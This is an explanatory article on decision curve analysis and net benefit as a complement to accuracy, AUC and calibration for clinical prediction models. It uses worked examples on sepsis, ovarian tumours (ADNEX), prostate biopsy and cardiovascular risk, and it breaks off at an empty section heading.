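# Decision curve analysis and net benefit as a check on accuracy and AUC in deployed AI systems

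## What do accuracy and AUC measure, and what do they leave out?

Decision curve analysis is a method from medical statistics for judging whether a prediction model is worth acting on. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 for models that estimate a patient's risk of disease. It compares following the model with acting on every case and with acting on none, using a single figure called net benefit, which weighs the good done by correct alarms against the harm done by false ones. Developers more often quote accuracy or the AUC, the area under a curve that shows how well a model ranks cases. Both are sound measures, but neither is enough to establish whether a hospital, a court or a bank should use the model.

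### From a probability to a yes or no

These models use recorded facts about a case to estimate the probability of an outcome, called the event. For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance that a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or that a borrower will default. A deployed system flags cases whose probability is at or above a set cut-off, and somebody acts on the flag.

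Take ten invented hospital patients, four of whom go on to develop sepsis. The prevalence, meaning the share of cases in which the event occurs, is therefore 40%. The model gives them these probabilities:

| Predicted probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

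If the cut-off sits at 0.40, the system flags five patients, and each of the ten lands in one of four boxes:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative | 4 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the system got right (here 7 of 10, or 70%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flagged (3 of 4, or 75%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it did not flag (4 of 6, or 67%). Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the event (3 of 5, or 60%).

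Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, and specificity among those who don't. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider PPV more relevant to clinicians because they don't know the outcome when a patient is flagged.

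Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis. A system that never raises a flag is right about 9,900 of them, so it is 99% accurate. A model that catches 80 of the 100 septic patients and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients produces 495 false alarms, and its accuracy is just under 95%. The drop in accuracy doesn't help us decide whether 80 early diagnoses justify 495 false alarms.

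In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the table in *The Finley Affair*, which shows that Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, was right 28 times, and missed 23 tornadoes. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, but it would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

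### Ranking: the ROC curve and AUC

All four measures depend on the cut-off. If it is lowered to 0.20 in the ten-patient example, the system catches all four septic patients but also flags three of the six others. Sensitivity rises to 100%, while specificity falls to 50% and PPV to 57%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis for every cut-off. As the cut-off moves down from the highest score among the ten patients, the curve rises by a quarter for each patient with sepsis and moves right by a sixth for each patient without. Each patient without sepsis adds a column one sixth wide to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of septic patients who scored higher. Of the four septic patients, one scored above the patient without sepsis at 0.80,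 three scored above those at 0.40 and 0.30, and all four scored above the remaining three. The total area is 19/24, or 0.79.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four septic patients and six others make 24 possible pairs, and the septic patient has the higher score in 19 of them. So the AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the event above a random case without it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this equivalence to radiologists with one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The reader ranked 2,642 of the 2,958 possible pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.893. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This ability to rank cases is usually called discrimination.

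AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all ten probabilities by 100 leaves it at 0.79. But the patient with the highest predicted risk now has a risk of 0.9%, and no sensible cut-off would flag anyone. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing its output by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against the more extensive operation that cancer calls for.

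*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) includes a short proof that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the sensitivity and false positive rate available at each corresponding cut-off. Repairing a model's probabilities this way makes them more believable but does not help the model separate the two groups.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should have the event. A crude check is to add up the predictions and compare the total with the number of events. The ten probabilities above sum to 4.0, and four patients developed sepsis. Dividing each probability by 100 reduces the sum to 0.04. ADNEX ranked patients well, but surgeons found 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

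Errors in predicted risk change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, validated on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771, and its predicted risks were about right. The version of the older Framingham model that NICE, England's health guidance body, had adopted had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore have meant treating nearly twice as many men.

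Calibration alone is not enough either. A model that gave all ten patients a 40% risk would match the overall frequency exactly but could not tell them apart.

### Is AUC misleading when events are rare?

There is a long-running quarrel about this. One side, for which *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* is a standard reference, holds that AUC flatters models of rare events, and prefers measures built on precision. The arithmetic behind the worry is correct. PPV depends on the prevalence, which Pollanen writes as $\pi$, and on the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

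$$\text{PPV} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{LR}}$$

At the cut-off of 0.40, the ten-patient model has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.33, or 2.25, which at a prevalence of 40% gives the PPV of 60% found earlier. If the same model separated the two groups equally well on a ward where 1% of patients develop sepsis, its AUC would still be 0.79, but its PPV would fall to 2.2%, or 44 false flags for every correct one.

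Pollanen examines the tools that score American defendants before trial. If 3% of defendants are later re-arrested for a violent offense, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according to published evidence.

Defenders of AUC accept all of this but don't consider it a fault. In simulations by Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, a model's AUC stayed the same whether events made up a half, a tenth or a hundredth of the cases. At one point on the ROC curve, PPV fell from 0.87 to 0.39 as events went from a tenth of the cases to a hundredth. PPV depends on how common events are in the population, while AUC describes only the model's ranking ability. In their 2024 review, Van Calster and colleagues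 also see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC), though they agree that it gives an incomplete assessment.

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a study of more than 17,000 hospital patients with COVID-19, describes a model for predicting who would need dialysis. The model had an AUC of 0.928 but identified only 37% of the patients who needed it. That sensitivity applies to only one cut-off. A lower cut-off would have found more of those patients but also raised more false alarms, so the low figure may be due as much to the choice of cut-off as to any defect in AUC. Still, an AUC of 0.928 does not mean that a model finds 93% of cases.

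AUC is useful early in a model's development. A value near 0.5 suggests that the inputs carry little information about the event, and no choice of cut-off will make such a model useful. Developers can also use AUC to compare candidate models on the same data before anyone has decided how to use them. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) defends AUC for uses outside medicine, such as predicting school dropout, and counts it as an advantage that chance is 0.5 in every data set, which makes comparison between data sets easier. Van Calster and colleagues are warier of such comparisons, because populations differ and a model may face an easier mix of patients in one place than in another. Both groups reject a universal pass mark such as 0.7.

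### Errors of unequal weight, and the alternative to the model

In the ten-patient example, the system makes three mistakes at either cut-off, so its accuracy is 70%. At 0.40 the mistakes are two false alarms and one missed case of sepsis, while at 0.20 all three are false alarms. A doctor would see a large difference between the two results, since a false alarm might mean an unnecessary course of antibiotics and a missed case might mean a death, but accuracy gives every error the same weight.

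AUC has a similar problem. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any one mistake between neighbours in the ranking raises the AUC by the same amount, wherever it occurs. The ranking of the ten patients has two such mistakes, with the healthy patient at 0.80 just above a septic one at 0.60, and the healthy patient at 0.30 just above a septic one at 0.20. Swapping both pairs raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88. But both patients in the first pair stay above the 0.40 cut-off and both in the second stay below it, so the better ranking leaves the numbers of true and false alarms unchanged.

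According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen stopped Finley's tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. He may have been wrong, but the percentage of correct forecasts could not have shown that, because it doesn't measure the harm a forecast does.

Accuracy and AUC also leave out what people would do without the model. One ward might already give antibiotics to every patient like these ten, while another waits for clear symptoms. If both install the system with the cut-off at 0.40, the first ward spares four patients needless treatment but withdraws treatment from one who has sepsis. The second ward treats three patients with sepsis earlier but gives two others drugs they do not need. The table of outcomes, the accuracy and the AUC are the same in both wards, yet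 the system could easily be harmful in one and helpful in the other.

The AUC has a built-in baseline of 0.5, but this represents a random ranking, which no ward uses to make decisions. Treating everybody or treating nobody amounts to giving all patients the same score, whether high or low. Both policies have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every pair of patients is tied and ties count half.

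## How does decision curve analysis weigh benefit against harm?

To tell which of the two wards gains from the sepsis system, we have to weigh missed cases of sepsis against needless courses of antibiotics. Decision curve analysis sets their relative weight based on how high a patient's risk must be before treatment is worthwhile, which doctors can usually judge.

### The threshold probability

Each of the four boxes has a value, or utility: $U_{TP}$ for a treated patient with sepsis, $U_{FP}$ for a treated patient without it, $U_{FN}$ for an untreated patient with sepsis, and $U_{TN}$ for an untreated patient without it. If a patient's risk of sepsis is $p$, the expected value of treating is $pU_{TP} + (1-p)U_{FP}$, and that of not treating is $pU_{FN} + (1-p)U_{TN}$.

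At a very low risk it is better not to treat, and at a very high risk it is better to treat. Somewhere in between the two options are equally good, and that risk is the threshold probability, $t$. Setting the two expressions equal at $p = t$ and collecting terms, as Millard and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, gives

$$t\,(U_{TP}-U_{FN}) = (1-t)\,(U_{TN}-U_{FP})$$

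The bracket on the left is what a patient with sepsis gains from treatment, or the benefit $B$. The bracket on the right is what a patient without sepsis loses by it, or the harm $H$. So

$$\frac{H}{B}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who treats patients only when their risk is at least 10% is judging the harm of a needless treatment to be one ninth (0.1/0.9) of the benefit of a needed one. Out of ten patients at exactly that risk, one benefits from treatment and nine are harmed, and the doctor considers the one patient's benefit equal to the combined harm to the other nine. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 false positives per true positive, a 20% threshold four, and a 50% threshold one.

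The same equation gives a threshold when the harms are known. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. As a rough measure of harm, it uses the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe illness: 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they find and treat it, 5 if a woman with a benign tumour has needless surgery, and 0 if she does not. The benefit of acting on a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of acting on a benign tumour is 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Reliable figures of this kind are rare, and most investigators ask clinicians for the threshold itself.

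### The formula for net benefit

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so one true positive can count as 1. Each false positive then counts as $-t/(1-t)$, and for a model tested on $n$ cases

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives when the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of $t$ or more. The threshold $t$ determines both whom the model flags and how heavily each false positive counts. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person assessed, so a model with a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as one that finds seven people with the event in every 100 and raises no false alarms.

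The formula has no separate term for false negatives because $B$, the difference between treating a patient with the event and missing one, already accounts for them. Each time the model misses such a patient, its total is 1 lower than if it had identified them.

The two default strategies have net benefits of their own. Acting on none produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. Acting on all catches every event and wrongly flags everyone else. If the prevalence is $\pi$, this gives

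$$\text{Net benefit of acting on all} = \pi - (1-\pi)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The net benefit of flagging everyone is close to the prevalence when the threshold probability $t$ is near zero, falls to 0 when $t$ equals the prevalence, and is negative above that. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, point out that a perfect model, which flags every event and nothing else, would have a net benefit equal to the prevalence. No model can do better, so if 1% of patients have the event, the maximum net benefit is 0.01, and a value that looks tiny may still be most of what is achievable.

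Suppose both wards use a threshold of 10%, which means they consider leaving a patient with sepsis untreated nine times as bad as treating a patient without it. With its cut-off at 0.40, the system had three true and two false positives among the ten patients, so its net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.278. Treating all ten patients has a net benefit of 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.333. The ward that used to treat nobody therefore gains 0.278 in net benefit by installing the system, while the ward that used to treat everybody loses 0.056.

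Part of the problem is that the cut-off of 0.40 doesn't match how ward staff weigh missed sepsis against needless antibiotics. If they lowered it to 0.10, the system would flag nine patients, including all four with sepsis, and its net benefit would be 0.4 − 0.5 × 1/9 = 0.344. That is slightly better than treating everybody, because it spares one patient needless antibiotics without missing any sepsis.

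### A worked example with ovarian tumours

Surgeons can use ADNEX to choose between a conservative operation and the more extensive one. Of the 894 women in the test that Van Calster and colleagues analysed, 434 had cancer and 460 had benign tumours. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of the others. Its net benefit is

$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.463 - 0.020 = 0.443$$

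| Strategy | Extensive surgery, cancer | Extensive surgery, benign tumour | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Operate extensively on all | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Operate extensively on none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible net benefit in this group is the prevalence, 0.485. ADNEX's net benefit is about 0.014 higher than that of extensive surgery for everyone. At this threshold, one true positive counts as much as nine false positives, so multiplying the difference by nine converts it to false positives avoided. The result is 0.13 per woman, equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary major operations per 100 women with no extra cancers missed.

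The phrase "with no extra cancers missed" describes an equivalent result, not the actual one. Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours but assigned 20 women with cancer to the smaller operation. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary extensive operations, those 20 misses cancel out 180 of the 296 spared operations. The remaining 116, divided by all 894 women, give the 13 per 100.

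ADNEX spared 14.8 needless operations for each cancer it missed, so anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 14.8 needless operations should reject it at this cut-off. Wynants and colleagues estimated that a missed cancer is as bad as 16 needless operations. A surgeon who accepts their estimate would do better to operate extensively on every woman in this group than to use ADNEX with a cut-off of 10%. The remedy is to lower the cut-off along with the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues found that when the two moved together, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

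*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a general rule for comparing a model with these two defaults without the net benefit formula. A model beats acting on no cases when the event rate among the cases it flags (the PPV) is above the threshold. It beats acting on all cases when the event rate among the cases it does not flag is below the threshold. ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 72% had cancer, and did not flag 316, of whom 6.3% had cancer. The 10% threshold lies between these two rates, so ADNEX beats both defaults.

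Van Calster and colleagues also corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low for these women. More women then crossed the 10% line, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, but net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the corrected model caught 13 more cancers and wrongly flagged 105 more women, or about eight per extra cancer. At a 10% threshold, up to nine false positives per extra cancer are acceptable.

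### Reading a decision curve

Each threshold reflects one view of the trade-off, and doctors and patients differ in their views, so a decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability over a reasonable range of thresholds. The plot has a line for each model and for the two defaults, acting on none and acting on all. The line for acting on none is flat at zero. The line for acting on all starts near the prevalence on the left and slopes down more and more steeply. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best for someone who holds that threshold.

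*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses an invented study of 100 men with raised PSA, a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer. Of the 100, 25 have a high-grade tumour that needs treatment. Urologists could biopsy all the men, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, 22 of whom have a high-grade tumour. Using the marker would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three high-grade tumours.

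| Threshold | Net benefit, biopsy all | Net benefit, biopsy if marker is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The net benefit lines for the marker and for biopsying everyone cross at a threshold just below 11%. A patient who is very worried about cancer, and would accept a biopsy at a risk of 5%, is better off having the biopsy without the marker test. A patient who would need a risk of 20% is better off with the marker. The marker therefore helps only some of the people who might take it, which its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% do not show on their own. On the same plot, the line for a statistical model with an AUC of 0.822 stays above all the alternatives except at very low thresholds. Since no urologist would routinely biopsy a man with a risk below 5%, the model is the best choice for everyone.

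In strict decision theory, the strategy with the higher net benefit is better, however small the difference. But tests take time and money, and some of them hurt. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper proposes asking clinicians how many people they would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer for an MRI scan is 30, then 1/30, or 0.033, is subtracted from the net benefit of any model that needs the scan. The same reasoning can be applied to ADNEX, which has a net benefit 0.0144 higher than extensive surgery for all. Since 1/0.0144 is about 69, that advantage is worth having for anyone who would examine 69 women to find one more cancer. Most surgeons presumably would, because the examination is mainly an ultrasound scan.

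Statisticians disagree about whether decision curves need error bars. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare choosing by net benefit to choosing between two bus routes home. If one takes 30 minutes on average and the other 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly replies, in effect, that a study's net benefit is an estimate that would differ in another sample, and recommends showing the uncertainty. The two positions are partly compatible, because the bus argument is about a choice that has to be made today, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help researchers decide whether to collect more data first.

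### Fixing the range of thresholds beforehand

The horizontal axis could cover threshold probabilities from 0 to 100%, but most of that range would not be of interest. Investigators should choose the relevant part before they see the curve.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a urologist explains which risk thresholds he considers reasonable for prostate biopsy. He would not do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so his own threshold is about 10%. He can imagine colleagues going down to 6% or 7%, but thinks nobody should go below 5%, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease and urologists do not biopsy every 70-year-old. About 4% of biopsies also cause an infection, and the chance of finding a dangerous cancer ought to be higher than that. An older man who dislikes medical procedures might hold out until his risk reached 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy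 at more than 20%. This gives a range of 5% to 20% without requiring the urologist to settle on a single correct threshold.

For the ADNEX model, discussions with clinicians from several countries led to a range of threshold probabilities from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations to find one cancer, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three to find two. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the largest and smallest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. For severe illness, the upper end of the range rarely exceeds 50%, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

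The threshold also has to reflect how well the treatment works. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm in a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, because it lowers that risk by 1 percentage point. For a drug that prevented 20% of heart attacks with the same rate of side effects, benefit would equal harm at a 5% risk. A more effective drug therefore lowers the threshold, even with the same model and patients.

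Investigators who look at the curve first can make the mistake of choosing the threshold from it. For example, they find that the model does best between 30% and 40% and recommend treating patients above that risk. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues call this a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding" because it gets the reasoning backwards. The range where a model does well reflects the model's performance, not how bad a missed cancer is. Choosing the range after seeing the curve also lets investigators show only the part where their model outperforms the alternatives.

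Other statistical methods for finding the best threshold in the data have the same flaw. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, ADNEX made the fewest mistakes at a cut-off of 31%, where its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 85%. In those data, 41% of the women had cancer. Among 1,000 such women, this cut-off would miss 49 cancers and spare 501 women a needless operation, or about ten women per missed cancer. If a missed cancer is as bad as 16 needless operations, this is worse than operating on everybody. The cut-off of 6% would miss eight cancers and spare 360 women, which is much better by the same measure.

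Rousson and Zumbrunn found something similar with a model of death from heart disease, built from the records of 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 1,403 of whom died of it within 30 years. They fixed the model's cut-off at 0.306, where the sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest. On the decision curve, the model's net benefit soon fell below that of the default strategies as the threshold moved away from 0.306 in either direction.

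Net benefit depends on a subjective choice of threshold, and Hoessly rightly warns that it becomes arbitrary if that threshold isn't anchored in the real harms and benefits of a particular action. But choosing a model without stating a threshold still involves a judgement about harms and benefits. Picking the model with the highest accuracy weighs a false positive and a false negative equally, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. Few doctors would defend either choice for cancer surgery. If nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, nobody can act on the model, and its net benefit is irrelevant.

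If the model's net benefit is highest across the whole chosen range of threshold probabilities, doctors can use the model without working out each patient's preferences. If it is highest in only part of the range, its benefit is unproven or limited to places where people's preferences fall in that part.

### Where the method came from

The central idea is much older than the method. In 1884, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published *The Numerical Measure of the Success of Predictions*. He assigned a profit to each correct prediction of an event and a loss to each false alarm, and called the average net profit per prediction the "utility of the method". Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that dividing this average by the profit from a correct prediction gives net benefit.

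Decision curve analysis would have helped in the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. He gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, or about 2.6 false alarms for each correct warning. Anyone who thought a timely warning was worth more than 2.6 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below 28%, should have preferred his forecasts to Gilbert's more accurate rule of always predicting "no tornado". General Hazen, given his fears about the forecasts, would have needed a much higher threshold.

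Threshold reasoning entered medicine in the 1970s. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in 1975. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

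Before decision curve analysis, researchers evaluating a model had to choose between statistics such as the AUC and a full decision analysis, which often required data they did not have. The method Vickers and Elkin proposed in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) needed only the data set used to test the model. They tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate. In a later paper, *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers and his co-authors describe the key advance as using the threshold both to classify patients and to weight the errors. By May 2019 more than 1,000 publications had cited the 2006 paper, though not all published decision curves are sound.

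### What the calculation takes for granted

Net benefit is reliable only if four assumptions hold. First, the threshold must express the true trade-off between harm and benefit, and people must act on it. An anxious doctor, for example, may order a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. Second, the decision must be yes or no. Third, acting on one case must not affect what can be done for another, as it does when staff are short. Fourth, the data must resemble the place where people will use the model. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a meta-analysis, reports an average net benefit of 0.28 for one version of ADNEX at the 10% threshold, but the expected range in a new centre was 0.05 to 0.68. The probability that the model would be useful there was 91%.

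## How can a model with a high AUC have no practical value?

A model helps only if it puts cases on the correct side of the decision maker's threshold, and a model can rank cases well without doing so. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for an event that 200 of them will have. At its cut-off, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, so it flags 160 of the 200 and 980 of the other 9,800. Its accuracy is 89.8%.

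If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, their means are 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(2.12/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is about 0.93, which many developers would consider good.

| Threshold | Net benefit, system | Net benefit, act on all | Net benefit, act on none |
|---|---|---|---|
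| 5% | 0.011 | −0.032 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0085 | −0.225 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, the 980 false alarms cancel out about 52 (980/19) of the 160 correct alarms, so the system is worth having. At a 20% threshold, they would cancel out 245 (980/4), more than the 160 the system found, so anyone with that threshold would do better to switch it off.

### Two conditions for beating the defaults

As with ADNEX, the event rates among flagged and unflagged cases show where the system stops being useful. Each condition has a short proof. A yes-or-no rule beats acting on none if its net benefit is above zero. Multiplying through by $n(1-t)$ gives

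$$\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff (1-t)\,TP>t\,FP$$

$$\iff TP>t\,(TP+FP) \iff \text{PPV}>t$$

The rule differs from acting on all only in the cases it leaves unflagged. Among these it misses $FN$ events and spares $TN$ other people, so it beats acting on all if

$$-\frac{FN}{n}+\frac{TN}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff t\,TN>(1-t)\,FN$$

$$\iff t\,(TN+FN)>FN \iff \frac{FN}{TN+FN}<t$$

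The last fraction is the event rate among unflagged cases. In the screening example it is 40 out of 8,860, or 0.45%, and the PPV is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. The system therefore beats both defaults only at thresholds between 0.45% and 14%.

This range depends on prevalence, so it cannot be determined from the AUC. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people had the event, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 67% and an event rate of 5.3% among people who were not flagged. The AUC would still be 0.93, but a threshold of 20% would lie well inside the useful range.

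The size of the gain also depends on how many cases the system flags. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, writes net benefit as

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{s}{1-t}\,(\text{PPV}-t)$$

where $s$ is the share of cases flagged. A rule with an excellent PPV that flags one case in 1,000 therefore has a very small net benefit.

### A badly placed cut-off

The screening system's loss at a 20% threshold occurs because its cut-off is too low. Under the same bell curves, a person scoring exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only about 3%. The PPV is higher, at 14%, because it averages over everyone above the cut-off, including people at very high risk.

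If the clinic raised the cut-off to the score that corresponds to a 20% risk, the system would flag about 91 people with the event and 122 without it. Its net benefit would rise from −0.0085 to 0.006, and its AUC would stay the same.

Miscalibration can cause the same harm even when the clinic chooses its cut-off correctly. Suppose the model overstates risk and predicts a 20% risk for a person whose real risk is 3%. A clinic that considers 20% the right threshold sets its cut-off there, flags the same 160 and 980 people, and ends up worse off than if it had ignored the model.

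### How miscalibration causes harm

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers simulated data sets of 500,000 cases each and distorted the correct risks to make them too high, too low, too extreme, or too close to the average. None of these distortions changed the AUC, but all of them lowered net benefit.

Some of the distorted models did worse than a default, which the two statisticians call clinically harmful. The two conditions explain when this happens:

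- Overestimation brings low-risk people into the flagged group, which can pull the PPV below the threshold. This caused harm at thresholds above the prevalence, where acting on none is the better default.
- Underestimation leaves high-risk people unflagged, which can push the event rate among them above the threshold. This caused harm at thresholds below the prevalence, where acting on all is the better default.
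- Predictions that were too extreme caused harm on both sides, because they overstate high risks and understate low ones.

Predictions that were too close to the average never caused harm. If such a prediction exceeds a high threshold, the person's real risk is even higher, so the flag is justified. Miscalibration did less damage when the AUC was higher or when the threshold was close to the prevalence.

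Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example from testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does no good if the tissue is benign. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue had an AUC of 0.85. On 315 patients from Indiana its AUC was 0.77, which many people would still call acceptable, but its predictions were much too extreme. The model did worse than acting on all at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than acting on none between 65% and 90%. The upper range probably matters more in practice, since a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving it in place. After recalibration, the model no longer did worse than either default.

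The NICE Framingham model, which overestimated cardiovascular risk, is a larger-scale example. In the British validation data, 8.7% of men and 6.6% of women developed cardiovascular disease within ten years, so the traditional threshold of 20% was well above the prevalence. Overestimation is dangerous at thresholds above the prevalence, and Van Calster and Vickers report that the model was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and above.

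### What good calibration guarantees

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a well-calibrated model does no worse in expectation than flagging everyone or flagging no one, provided the cut-off equals the threshold $t$. Everyone the model flags has a predicted risk of at least $t$, and those predictions are right on average, so the PPV is at least $t$. By the same reasoning, the event rate among the unflagged is at most $t$.

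A model that gets only the average risk and the overall spread of predictions right, which is called weak calibration, does not have this guarantee. The guarantee also holds only in expectation, so a model can still fall below a default in a particular sample by chance.

A model may also do no worse than a default because it doesn't change any decisions. Suppose the screening system reported only two probabilities, 14% for the people it flags and 0.45% for everyone else. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.85. But at a 20% threshold, both probabilities are too low to act on, so the clinic would treat no one, as it would without the system. At a 0.3% threshold, it would treat everyone.

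One such model, in Hoessly's analysis of data from the large international heart attack trial GUSTO-I, predicts death from the patient's sex and one measure from the heart tracing. At risk thresholds above about 23%, it flags nobody, so its net benefit is zero.

The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. In an invented example from Hoessly, a model gives 50 men and 50 women predictions of either 80% or 20%, and the threshold is 50%:

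| Group | Predicted risk | People | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The event occurs in 80% of the 50 people with a prediction of 80% and in 20% of the 50 with a prediction of 20%, so the model is calibrated overall. Its net benefit is 0.30, compared with 0 for acting on everyone or on no one. But the men it flags have a risk below the threshold, and the women it doesn't flag have a risk above it. Acting on every woman and no man, without any model, would have a net benefit of 0.34.

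Calibration isn't strictly necessary either. A model that predicts risks of 80% and 20% when the actual risks are 90% and 10% is miscalibrated, but it still puts everyone on the correct side of a 50% threshold.

### Two calculators for prostate biopsy

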